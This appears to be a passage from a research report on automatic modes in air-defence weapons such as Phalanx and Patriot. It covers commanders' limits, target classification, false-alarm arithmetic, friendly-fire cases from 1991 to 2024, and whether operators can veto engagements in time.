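According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a human can track and engage. This works for a raid that builds up on the screen, but for a single fast missile that appears at the horizon, the operator needs to have switched beforehand.

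### Limits a commander can set

Within a mode, commanders can narrow what the weapon may fire at. Each restriction protects something and leaves a gap.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No-fire sector | Shots towards an escort ship or a town | A 30-degree sector leaves a twelfth of the horizon uncovered |
| Safe corridor | Shots at friendly aircraft on an agreed route | An enemy can fly down it, and a damaged or lost aircraft may stray outside |
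| Altitude gate | Shots at airliners cruising far above a sea-skimming missile | A missile that climbs and then dives may fall outside the gate |
| Speed gate | Shots at helicopters and other slow aircraft | Slow attack drones get through, and fast friendly jets remain at risk |
| Weapons control order | Shots at tracks that nobody has identified well enough | Time spent on identification, or missed threats |
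| Time limit | Automatic fire long after the danger has passed | The period may run out during an attack |

A weapons control order sets how sure a crew must be before firing. Under "weapons hold", the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" allows fire only at tracks identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows it at any track not identified as friendly. The main difference is over unknown tracks, which a crew may shoot at under "free" but not under "tight". "Free" therefore suits airspace unlikely to contain friendly or civilian aircraft, and is too dangerous to use near an airport.

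Crews cannot turn every such order into a setting. For example, a gun that reacts to speed and course has no setting that directly corresponds to "tight". If the order requires a positive identification that the gun cannot make, the crew have to take the gun out of automatic mode, unless the order makes an exception for self-defence.

After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, imposed a rule stricter than an ordinary weapons hold. Patriot crews could fire only with specific authorisation from the Air Force, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction turned out to do no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but if the Iraqis had fired another salvo, people under it might have died as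 a result.

Limits also add up. If a commander sets five, and each independently excludes 2 per cent of real threats, together they exclude 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. The commander can accept that if another layer of defence covers the gap, but it is a large gap for a gun that is the ship's last defence.

### One ship's watch

Old US Navy training slides hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) show how a ship's weapons move from locked to ready. The slides cite a tactical note that seems to date from 1994, so current practice may differ. The ship below is imaginary, but its weapon states come from the slides.

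A destroyer leaves its home port in the most restrictive state, FAS's *WEAPON POSTURE 3*, in which the captain has custody of the firing devices, and the ammunition is locked up. Moving to a readier state can take several hours, so the captain has to order the change based on intelligence, long before anything hostile appears on the radar.

For the transit through a tense region, the crew reinstall the firing devices. FAS's *WEAPON POSTURE 1* allows automatic tracking and engagement at the command's discretion, but according to a note on the same slide, no weapon can fire until operators take further steps. "Auto engage" can therefore be on while firing still requires human action, much as with Patriot's launchers on standby. Everyone on watch has to know what still prevents firing and what would remove that barrier. FAS's *WEAPON SYSTEM POSTURES* presents the scheme as a way for a group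 commander to put all his ships in one known state, which helps crews keep track.

Then another ship reports that missile launchers are moving on the coast. FAS's *SHIP SYSTEMS CONFIGURATION* adds a final "tactical" state and bases the choice of state on the local threat, current intelligence, and the ship's own capabilities and limitations. The captain orders the tactical state, or the tactical action officer does if the captain has delegated the authority. The crew enable the launchers. Before anyone puts Phalanx in automatic mode, the watch needs to know where the ship's helicopter is and when the carrier's jets are due back. Missiles come over the horizon, and the ship shoots them all down.

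A warning prompts the switch to automatic mode, but nothing forces the switch back, which depends on somebody concluding that no second salvo is coming. An officer who switches back too early may lose the ship, whereas waiting another hour usually does no harm, so waiting always looks safer. With the earlier figures for traffic and errors, staying in automatic mode for eight hours instead of ten minutes raises the risk of a wrong engagement from about 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 150. Some of the aircraft that pass in those hours may be friendly jets returning from the same fight.

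A new watch may also take over in the meantime without knowing everything the old one knew. On 22 December 2024, the watch changed aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg while F-18s were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The cruiser shot down one jet, whose crew ejected, and fired at a second.

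The captain chose to fire, rather than an automatic mode left on by mistake. Investigators found his decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The U.S. Navy also blamed a lack of cohesion across the carrier's group of ships. But the same fault in IFF would have affected an automatic rule that depended on it.

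The correction was also slow. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that the battle watch captain, one of the officers on duty, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A time limit on automatic mode would at least restore the safer setting without anyone having to remember to do it, but the crew would have to keep renewing automatic mode during a long attack.

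### Whether activation is the decision to use force

Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive in 2023, thinks a Phalanx in automatic mode already involves enough human judgment. The command authorises the crew to use the gun to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic. Horowitz compares this with a future air-to-air missile that searches for its target after launch. Nobody can overrule the missile in flight, but a commander has authorised the force and a person has launched it.

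Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes the same case as a general rule in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He holds that human judgment is sufficient if the engagement follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack, and that the weapon may then complete the sequence unsupervised. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Supervising each munition would take 40 operators for an attack that lasts seconds.

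The argument for deciding in advance is strongest when the commander knows the place, the time and the threat. A captain on the open sea, with no friendly aircraft in the air and missiles on the way, can judge the situation better before the attack than an operator with five seconds can during it. Any missile that then appears is one the captain expected, so there is little left to decide.

However, the person who activates the weapon knows only the situation at that moment. An airliner may be late, or a friendly helicopter may take off. Work's bomb is a weaker comparison than it looks because it is semi-autonomous, meaning that a person selected that particular group of vehicles. An officer who puts a gun in automatic mode before a raid has approved only a category of target and must rely on the limits to exclude everything else.

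Work's history of American weapons also shows that the Pentagon has treated long search times and large search areas as dangerous in themselves. In the 1990s it began developing LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. The weapon passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. An automatic mode that stays on all day raises the same worry, although a crew can watch it and switch it off.

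Limits set in advance may not be enough to replace that supervision. Bode and Watts distinguish control through the weapon's design, the conditions of its use (where, when and for how long), and what people can do when it selects a target. They argue that strict design and conditions cannot make up for an operator who has no real control at that last stage. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is less concerned about Phalanx and Iron Dome because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and allow humans to override them. That reasoning is much weaker where aircraft with people aboard can also fit the weapon's rule for engaging targets.

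Activation also has to be deliberate to count as a decision. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" activated the weapon in the mechanical sense, but he had not decided to shoot at anything. Work's principles would exclude this case too, because they require anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to have enough information about the system, the target and the surroundings.

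Horowitz and Work are right about a short activation against an attack already under way, provided that the person who orders it understands what the weapon will do. Their claim becomes weaker with every hour the weapon stays in automatic mode, because the facts behind the order go out of date. Work notes that Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which he calls especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. That ability is useful only if somebody is checking whether the original reasons still hold. The Department of Defense directive requires "appropriate care" from those who direct and operate these weapons as well as from those who authorise them. Leaving the weapon in automatic mode after the raid is a new decision, whoever is legally responsible, and someone on watch needs to be assigned to make it.

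## Target categories: what the machine recognises and what the operator must know

A weapon recognises a target category, such as anti-ship missiles, only by what it can measure. Its radar gives an object's range, direction, height, speed and course, and the strength of its echo. A receiver may pick up the object's own radar signals, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment registers whether the object answered an interrogation signal. No sensor measures who owns the object, who is on board or what the pilot intends. The category therefore contains every object whose measurements fit the chosen criteria, including objects the crew never thought of.

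The signs are also only estimates. Suppose a radar fixes an object's position with an error of about 30 metres. If the computer calculates speed from two fixes a second apart, the error is about 42 m/s, enough to make a jet flying at 180 m/s appear to exceed a threshold of 200 m/s. With fixes five seconds apart, the error shrinks to about 8.5 m/s. Many radars also measure speed directly from the shift in the echo's frequency, but only for movement towards or away from the radar. Waiting usually improves the classification but uses up time the defender may not have.

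### One rule at three speeds

In an invented example, a ship's gun has a rule to engage any track that is closing, flying low, moving faster than 600 metres a second and giving no IFF reply. That speed is about 1.8 times the speed of sound near the surface, where hardly any aircraft can fly that fast. The table shows what happens when the crew lower the minimum speed and keep the other conditions the same.

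| Speed gate | Threats that qualify | Threats that don't | Harmless objects that can qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m/s | Supersonic sea-skimming missiles | Subsonic missiles, drones | Almost none |
| 200 m/s | Both kinds of missile | Drones at 50 m/s | A fighter returning at 250 m/s with a failed transponder |
| 40 m/s | Missiles and most attack drones | Hovering or very slow drones | Helicopters, light aircraft, airliners near an airport |

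A gun set to engage only objects faster than 600 metres per second would not have fired at the Exocets that hit USS Stark. With the minimum set at 200, it could have fired at them, but then only a working identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder would keep a returning fighter out of the target category. If 100 friendly jets return low and fast in a day and 2 per cent have an IFF fault, two of them qualify as targets.

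IFF faults can also become more frequent when many batteries and friendly aircraft share the same sky. According to an Army lessons-learned briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), aircraft transponders jammed in tests and exercises because they received too many requests.

### Classification and identification

Classification is working out what kind of object a track is, and identification is working out whose side it is on. If a crew correctly classify a fighter but misidentify it as an enemy, a flight plan or a radio call may reveal the mistake. If the computer classifies the fighter as a missile, the crew may never look for a flight plan, since they wouldn't expect a missile to have one.

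Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 depended unusually heavily on classification. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. A crew that saw the label "aircraft" was therefore not generally tasked with shooting at it, whatever its IFF reply. Both friendly aircraft that Patriot destroyed had been labelled as missiles.

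### How often an alarm is false

Suppose a radar follows 1,000 tracks in a day and 10 of them are hostile. The weapon's rule flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, that produces 9.5 true alarms (0.95 × 10) and 9.9 false ones (0.01 × 990). Slightly more than half the alarms are false, even though the rule classifies 99 per cent of the harmless tracks correctly.

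In general, if h is the share of tracks that are hostile, d the share of hostile tracks detected, and f the false-alarm rate on harmless ones,

share of alarms that are false = f × (1 − h) / [f × (1 − h) + d × h]

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: 1,000 tracks, 10 hostile, f = 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Ordinary day with a better rule, f = 0.01% | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
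| Raid: 50 tracks, 40 hostile, f = 1% | 38 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

The rule misclassifies the same share of harmless tracks during the raid as on the ordinary day, and only the mix of traffic differs. An operator who learns to trust the weapon during a raid will therefore trust it too much once traffic returns to normal.

By the same arithmetic, a missing IFF reply proves little. If none of the 10 hostile objects replies and 5 per cent of the 990 harmless ones fail to reply, 59.5 tracks are silent, of which only 10, about 17 per cent, are hostile.

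Requiring agreement between two sensors that each give false alarms 1 per cent of the time cuts the rate to 0.01 per cent, but only if their errors are independent. If the same thing causes false alarms in both, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one report.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and locked on to a third, whose pilot fired at the battery.

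| | British Tornado | US F-16 | US F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (local) | 23 March | 24 March | 2 April |
| Classification | Anti-radiation missile | Hostile; exact label not reported | Ballistic missile |
| Mode | The crew decided to launch | Automatic and unattended, according to the press | Automatic against ballistic missiles, launchers on standby until ordered to ready |
| Decision time | About one minute | Not reported | Seconds |
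| IFF | Failed on the aircraft; one set of codes missing at the battery | Not reported | Not reported |
| Deaths | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, it had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired. The interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

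The computer had compared the track's flight path and other characteristics with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado happened to meet them. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

IFF had problems on both the aircraft and the battery. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could send encrypted requests, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have made no difference if the whole transponder had lost power, but the Board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

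The missing reply also misled the crew by seeming to confirm the software's label. Patriot's software used the lack of an IFF response as one of its signs of a hostile missile, so when the crew queried the track and got no reply, they were partly seeing the same evidence again.

One cause the Board lists is "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, points out that the other Tornado had a working IFF, and that a crew who knew the two aircraft were flying as a pair would have been more likely to override the label.

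The crew had about a minute, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. However, the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have allowed it to destroy their radar or kill them.

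US investigators found no negligence. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among the causes. The Board also found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures and that the navigator had not disabled the IFF. These findings weakened early reports that the airmen had strayed from a safe zone or left their IFF off.

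About 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, and AP reported no American casualties. According to Government Executive, the radar had misidentified the aircraft as hostile, and the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, which would mean that nobody was supervising the weapon.

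This account relies on press reports. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said only that the automated mode was a possible cause. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) confirms that the F-16 fired on the battery and that nobody was hurt, but does not mention the mode.

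The pilot seems to have made an identification error of his own. Coyle thought the pilot probably knew that a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known that it was American. His missile also shows that an object can be dangerous whichever side owns it. The battery would have been correct to classify it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the radar.

Patriot missiles destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to the carrier Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. According to US Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front picked up the same track and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each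 report made the other units more confident. When an officer ordered the launchers brought to ready, the system engaged the aircraft automatically.

Central Command's summary did not explain how so many people had mistaken a jet for a ballistic missile. Hawley instead blames radar interference, saying that the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker, and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, nobody misclassified the jet itself, and tighter criteria for telling jets from missiles might not have saved it. If shared interference produced the track on several radars, the two batteries' agreement was also much weaker evidence of a missile than it appeared.

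Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, adds details in *Blue On Blue* from Army sources, some of them unnamed. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The operators could have called up the track's measured speed, which would have distinguished a missile from an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the track of White's companion change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, examined the flight data and held fire.

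That comparison is the best evidence in these cases that a simple check can prevent a wrong shot, though it comes from one journalist. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so outsiders may never be able to test it.

The problem predated the invasion. Riggs's team had earlier been watching soldiers prepare to respond to an apparent missile when a contractor burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had also had false missile tracks before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that operational tests had revealed misclassifications years earlier, but that this information had not reached operators' training.

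### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. The Board also named three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire cases:

- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
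- Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic procedures, its displays and its software suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The Board's figures give a real base rate of nine enemy missiles to about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft, roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. The same two losses account for 18 per cent of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts for US Patriot units in the whole war. To reduce the expected number of such losses in a war of that size to 0.1, the defenders would have to cut the rate to one in 410,000 sorties.

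The one-in-20,000 figure also measures the machine and the crews together. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, and the crews evidently did not fire at most of them. The day after White's death, the battery that had fired at him saw fifteen apparent ballistic missiles at once, and its officers no longer trusted the system enough to shoot.

The Board recommended fixing IFF, creating safe return corridors, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control over major actions. It also wanted training to include "unbriefed surprises" (quoted in Hawley). More operator control slows the response, which matters most in a heavy ballistic missile attack, and the Board accepted that defending against one would require a largely automatic design. The U.S. Army later reported software changes to improve identification, classification and track matching, but did not publish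 error rates that would show how much the changes helped.

The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* reports that friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026, and that US Central Command confirmed all six crew members were safe. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* leaves open whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery was responsible, and says it is hard to see why Patriot would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile. The events of 2003 show that such confusion is possible, but they are not evidence that it happened in Kuwait.

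### Two accidents with Phalanx

Phalanx has a much simpler task, but ships have hit the wrong thing with it too.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of allied ships. One crashed soon after launch. The other flew towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that gives a false radar echo. The Fandom wiki article *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* says the Phalanx on the escorting frigate Jarrett was in an automatic target-acquisition mode when it locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds reportedly hit Missouri, two to three miles away, without injuring anyone.

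The Naval History and Heritage Command's official account, *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, confirms the attack, the decoys and the interception by the British destroyer Gloucester, but does not mention Jarrett. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says that Jarrett did not fire at the missile, which was out of range. Jarrett may still have fired at the chaff, but neither source confirms it.

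The wiki's version also doesn't explain why the gun would have engaged the chaff. A chaff cloud drifts slowly once it has opened, so a speed gate ought to exclude it. Perhaps the gun picked up the chaff while it was still moving fast. A no-fire sector covering Missouri would have prevented the hits even if the gun had misclassified the chaff.

The Japanese case is better established. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target for its gunners. Both aviators ejected and the ship rescued them. A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). After investigating, the Japanese Defense Agency instead blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain, according to the newspaper's October report, *Human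 Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

The short gap between the aircraft and the target left little room for a mistake. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial entry, puts the aircraft at 700 feet and 340 knots, with the target 5.5 to 6 km behind it, or about half a minute later. Both were low and approaching the ship at much the same speed, and the aircraft was far larger than the two-metre target. A gun released too early would encounter the aircraft first. The crew knew that a friendly aircraft was there, but that knowledge could protect it only if they kept the gun from firing until the aircraft was clear.

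### What an operator must know

Bode and Watts list three conditions for meaningful human control over a particular attack. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They also need to understand the situation around them, and they must be able to question the machine's choice. The accidents make the first two conditions more concrete. Before a weapon goes into automatic mode, its operator should be able to answer these questions:

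1. **Which categories has the crew armed, in measured terms?** "Anti-radiation missiles" sounds narrow. The criteria that Patriot's software applied to the Tornado were very broad.

2. **What else shows the same signs?** For a ship's gun, the look-alikes include a jet returning low and fast. For Patriot in 2003, they included a jet descending towards its base.

3. **What false alarms have other crews seen?** An operator who knows that interference can create convincing missile tracks has a reason to check the speed before believing the symbol.

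4. **Which sensors and IFF modes are working, at both ends?** The Patriot crew's equipment could not ask every IFF question, and the Tornado's crew didn't know that their transponder was silent. The watch on USS Gettysburg later worked with an IFF fault that nobody had told them about.

5. **What friendly and civil traffic is nearby, and where will it be in the next few minutes?** Aircraft returning from a raid are the obvious danger, because they fly towards the defender.

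6. **What will the weapon do if nobody acts, and which routine order would make it fire?** The officer who wanted the launchers ready didn't have the answer when he needed it.

Operators cannot find all of this out for themselves. Engineers have to explain the criteria, other units have to report their false tracks, and headquarters has to share aircraft movements. The soldiers who shot down White would have struggled to guard against an error that other people had seen and failed to report.

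Such knowledge is also useful only if it leads to a check that the operator has time to make. An instruction to read the measured speed before readying the launchers is more useful than a vague warning that aircraft can look like missiles, at least when there are a few seconds to spare.

### When a trained classifier replaces the rule

Against drones, developers increasingly supplement or replace fixed rules with software trained on camera images. This can help because a small drone and a gull may have similar speeds and radar echoes but look different on camera. If the image software and the radar rule err independently, and each mistakes 1 per cent of harmless objects for drones, requiring both to classify an object as a drone cuts the rate to 0.01 per cent. However, this also misses more drones. If each method detects 95 per cent of drones, the combination detects only about 90 per cent.

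The operator's second question, about look-alikes, becomes much harder to answer. The software might label a gull against low sun or a balloon trailing a string as a "drone" for reasons that even its developers cannot readily state, so they have to find the look-alikes by testing.

To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 per cent, testers need about 30,000 harmless objects in a row without a false alarm (−ln 0.05 ÷ 0.0001). The objects must also be independent examples from the conditions in which the weapon will operate, so 30,000 frames of the same gull on a clear afternoon would be weak evidence.

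Accurate results from a demonstration can still mislead. Suppose testers show the software 500 drones and 500 birds, and it detects 95 per cent of the drones and raises false alarms over 1 per cent of the birds. That gives 475 true alarms and 5 false ones, so about 99 per cent of alarms are correct. Over an airfield with 10 drones among 1,000 objects, the same software produces slightly more false alarms than true ones. A buyer therefore needs to know the two error rates and the expected traffic, as well as the number of drones the system shot down.

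A camera also leaves identification mostly unsolved. The software may recognise a commercial quadcopter every time, but if both armies fly that model, the label doesn't show whose it is. The defender still needs a friendly signal, a flight plan or a call to the neighbouring unit. A friendly drone that loses its radio link is in much the same position as the Tornado with the dead transponder.

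## Whether an operator can interrupt in time

Knowing which mistakes a weapon makes is useful only if the operator can turn that knowledge into a stopped shot. An interruption takes five steps, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. The operator notices that the weapon is about to engage something, or has already fired.
2. He understands that the target may be the wrong one.
3. He decides to stop the engagement, although the target may be real after all.
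4. He uses the right control or gives the right order.
5. The weapon receives the command while there is still something to stop, and obeys it.

If each of the five steps works nine times in ten when the earlier ones have worked, the veto succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 per cent.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide but believed the label on the screen, so they never got past step 2. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" before the loss of the F/A-18 failed at step 4, because the order did the opposite of what he intended.

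USS Gettysburg's mistaken shots in December 2024 show a failure at step 3. People had launched those missiles, but stopping them posed much the same problem as stopping an automatic launch. At 11:25 p.m. the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the group had seen an enemy cruise missile, according to Air Force Times. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser fired both its missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. Nearly five minutes passed without an order to stop, even as word of the mistake spread. The first missile hit its jet, and the second burned out and passed a plane-length or two behind another. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but had not fired at it, so an order could still have mattered after both launches. The published times are not precise enough to show whether an instant order would have prevented the second launch.

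The U.S. Navy partly blames a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues who speak up firmly when they see an error.

### What is left to stop after firing

In American air defence, the order "cease fire" prevents further shots but lets missiles already in the air continue to the target. The order "hold fire" also requires stopping those missiles from hitting it, if technically possible.

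| Weapon | What the operator can still do after it fires | What is beyond his control |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun | End the burst and prevent the next one | Shells already in the air |
| Patriot | Abort the interceptor in flight | The time lost if the target was real |
| Laser | Switch off the beam | Damage the beam has already done |
| Vehicle protection | Switch the system off before the next rocket | The shot under way |

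A laser usually has to hold its beam on one spot for some seconds to burn through, so an operator who switches it off early may save the target. An operator who stops a gun can only limit how many shells it fires.

Patriot's abort is in principle the most useful of these options, but the loss of the F/A-18 shows that it helps little when the crew believe the target is real. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged a jet.

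An abort can also be a dangerous mistake. An interceptor flying at 800 metres a second takes 25 seconds to reach a target 20 km away. If the operator aborts it after 20 seconds and the target turns out to be a real missile, they have used up much of the time for a second shot.

### The veto against the clock

Assume that an alert, practised operator needs ten seconds to deal with a doubtful target: two to notice it, five to check one fact such as its measured speed, two to decide and one to press the button. The gun in the table locks on at 5 km and fires when the target is 2 km away. These figures are invented for illustration. The drone times use the same assumptions as the earlier examples, and the minute for Patriot is roughly the time the crew had before firing at the Tornado.

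| Case | Time for a veto before the first shot | What a ten-second check can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun, missile at 900 m/s | 3.3 s | Nothing, because the gun fires first |
| Close-in gun, missile at 300 m/s | 10 s | A veto with no time to spare |
| Close-in gun, friendly jet at 250 m/s | 12 s | A veto with two seconds to spare |
| Patriot, aircraft | About 60 s, plus up to 25 s for an abort | Several checks |
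| Counter-drone gun, one drone | 147 s | Many checks |
| Counter-drone gun, 40 drones | 3.7 s each | Checks on 14 drones and none on the other 26 |

The operator formally has a veto but in practice cannot use it against the 900 m/s missile, or against the 26 drones they don't get to. The same is true of a vehicle's protection system, which has less than half a second to act, and of many Patriot engagements against ballistic missiles.

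This matters little for the 900 m/s missile, because almost nothing harmless fits that target category. The returning jet is more worrying. An operator who reacted at once could save it, but one who glanced at another screen for three seconds would be too late. A navy could truthfully call this gun supervised, even though the supervision would probably fail on an ordinary watch.

### The gun at Lohatla

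On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 in a burst that probably ended before anyone could react. They were training at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, on their unit's first day with live ammunition. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing the same way. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells along the line in under a second.

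A board of inquiry traced the swing to a mechanical failure. A connection between the selector lever for the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, as Semono reported in *Lekota* (2008). Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the Army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out both a software fault and human negligence. Richard Young, who headed a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. His information suggested that the crew had not fitted the end-stops, physical barriers that keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc. His claim is compatible with the board's finding about the cause, because missing end-stops would explain why nothing halted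 the gun after a broken connection made it swing. But Young was an outsider, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the stops were in place.

The length of the burst is uncertain too. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds. Mail & Guardian's earlier article, *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), repeated another newspaper's story that an officer tried to stop the gun while it fired hundreds of shells. That story is the least reliable of the four accounts because it appeared a day after the accident and conflicts with the minister's account.

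If the burst lasted two seconds or less, nobody at another gun could have stopped it. The gun's own crew might have cut a two-second burst short by releasing the trigger, but only if they reacted immediately and the firing mechanism still responded. The deaths would have been easier to prevent beforehand. The manufacturer could have reported the failure abroad, the Army could have inspected the pins, and the crews could have stopped firing and moved out of the way while the repaired gun was tested.

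The gun was in manual mode and was not choosing targets, so the accident is not evidence about automatic target selection. It is relevant because a stop button depends on step 5. Lekota explained that in the gun's electric mode a computer kept the barrels within set boundaries, whereas in manual mode the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrel. The clamp evidently did not hold. A solid end-stop is a better safeguard than an operator against this kind of failure because it works without anyone having to notice, understand or decide anything.

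### Attention, trust and skill

After the Patriot losses of 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, led the search for an answer.

Hawley believes that people cannot stay highly alert for long while nothing unusual happens. Watching for a rare event is tiring mental work. Automation also gives the operator more to watch, because a complex system has more components whose status can change. Cowen and Williams name monotony, fatigue and long stable periods with few important decisions as causes of complacency. None of them gives a measured rate at which attention falls.

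Given the earlier traffic figures, a weapon left permanently in automatic mode would wrongly engage a target about once every 50 days, or once every 150 watches at three watches a day. An operator could therefore finish a deployment without seeing any of the wrong engagements he is there to stop.

Even an alert operator can develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, when a system is usually right. Checking less is sensible at first, because if a label is correct 99 times in 100, an operator who spends ten seconds checking each one wastes nearly all of that effort and may let a real missile through. But after months of wasted checks, operators stop checking. Hawley thinks the Army's training of Patriot crews made this worse, but he also warns that operators who trust the automation too little may hold it back during a saturation attack until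 the attack overwhelms them.

Hawley says there is considerable evidence that people who have been watching an automated system are slower to detect something abnormal and take longer to regain control. Over the long term they lose basic proficiency, as has happened to airline pilots who rely too heavily on automatic flight controls. Yet after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and used less experienced people, apparently assuming that a more automated weapon needs less expertise. Hawley argues that it often needs more, because operators have to understand how the software produces its results to tell when they are wrong.

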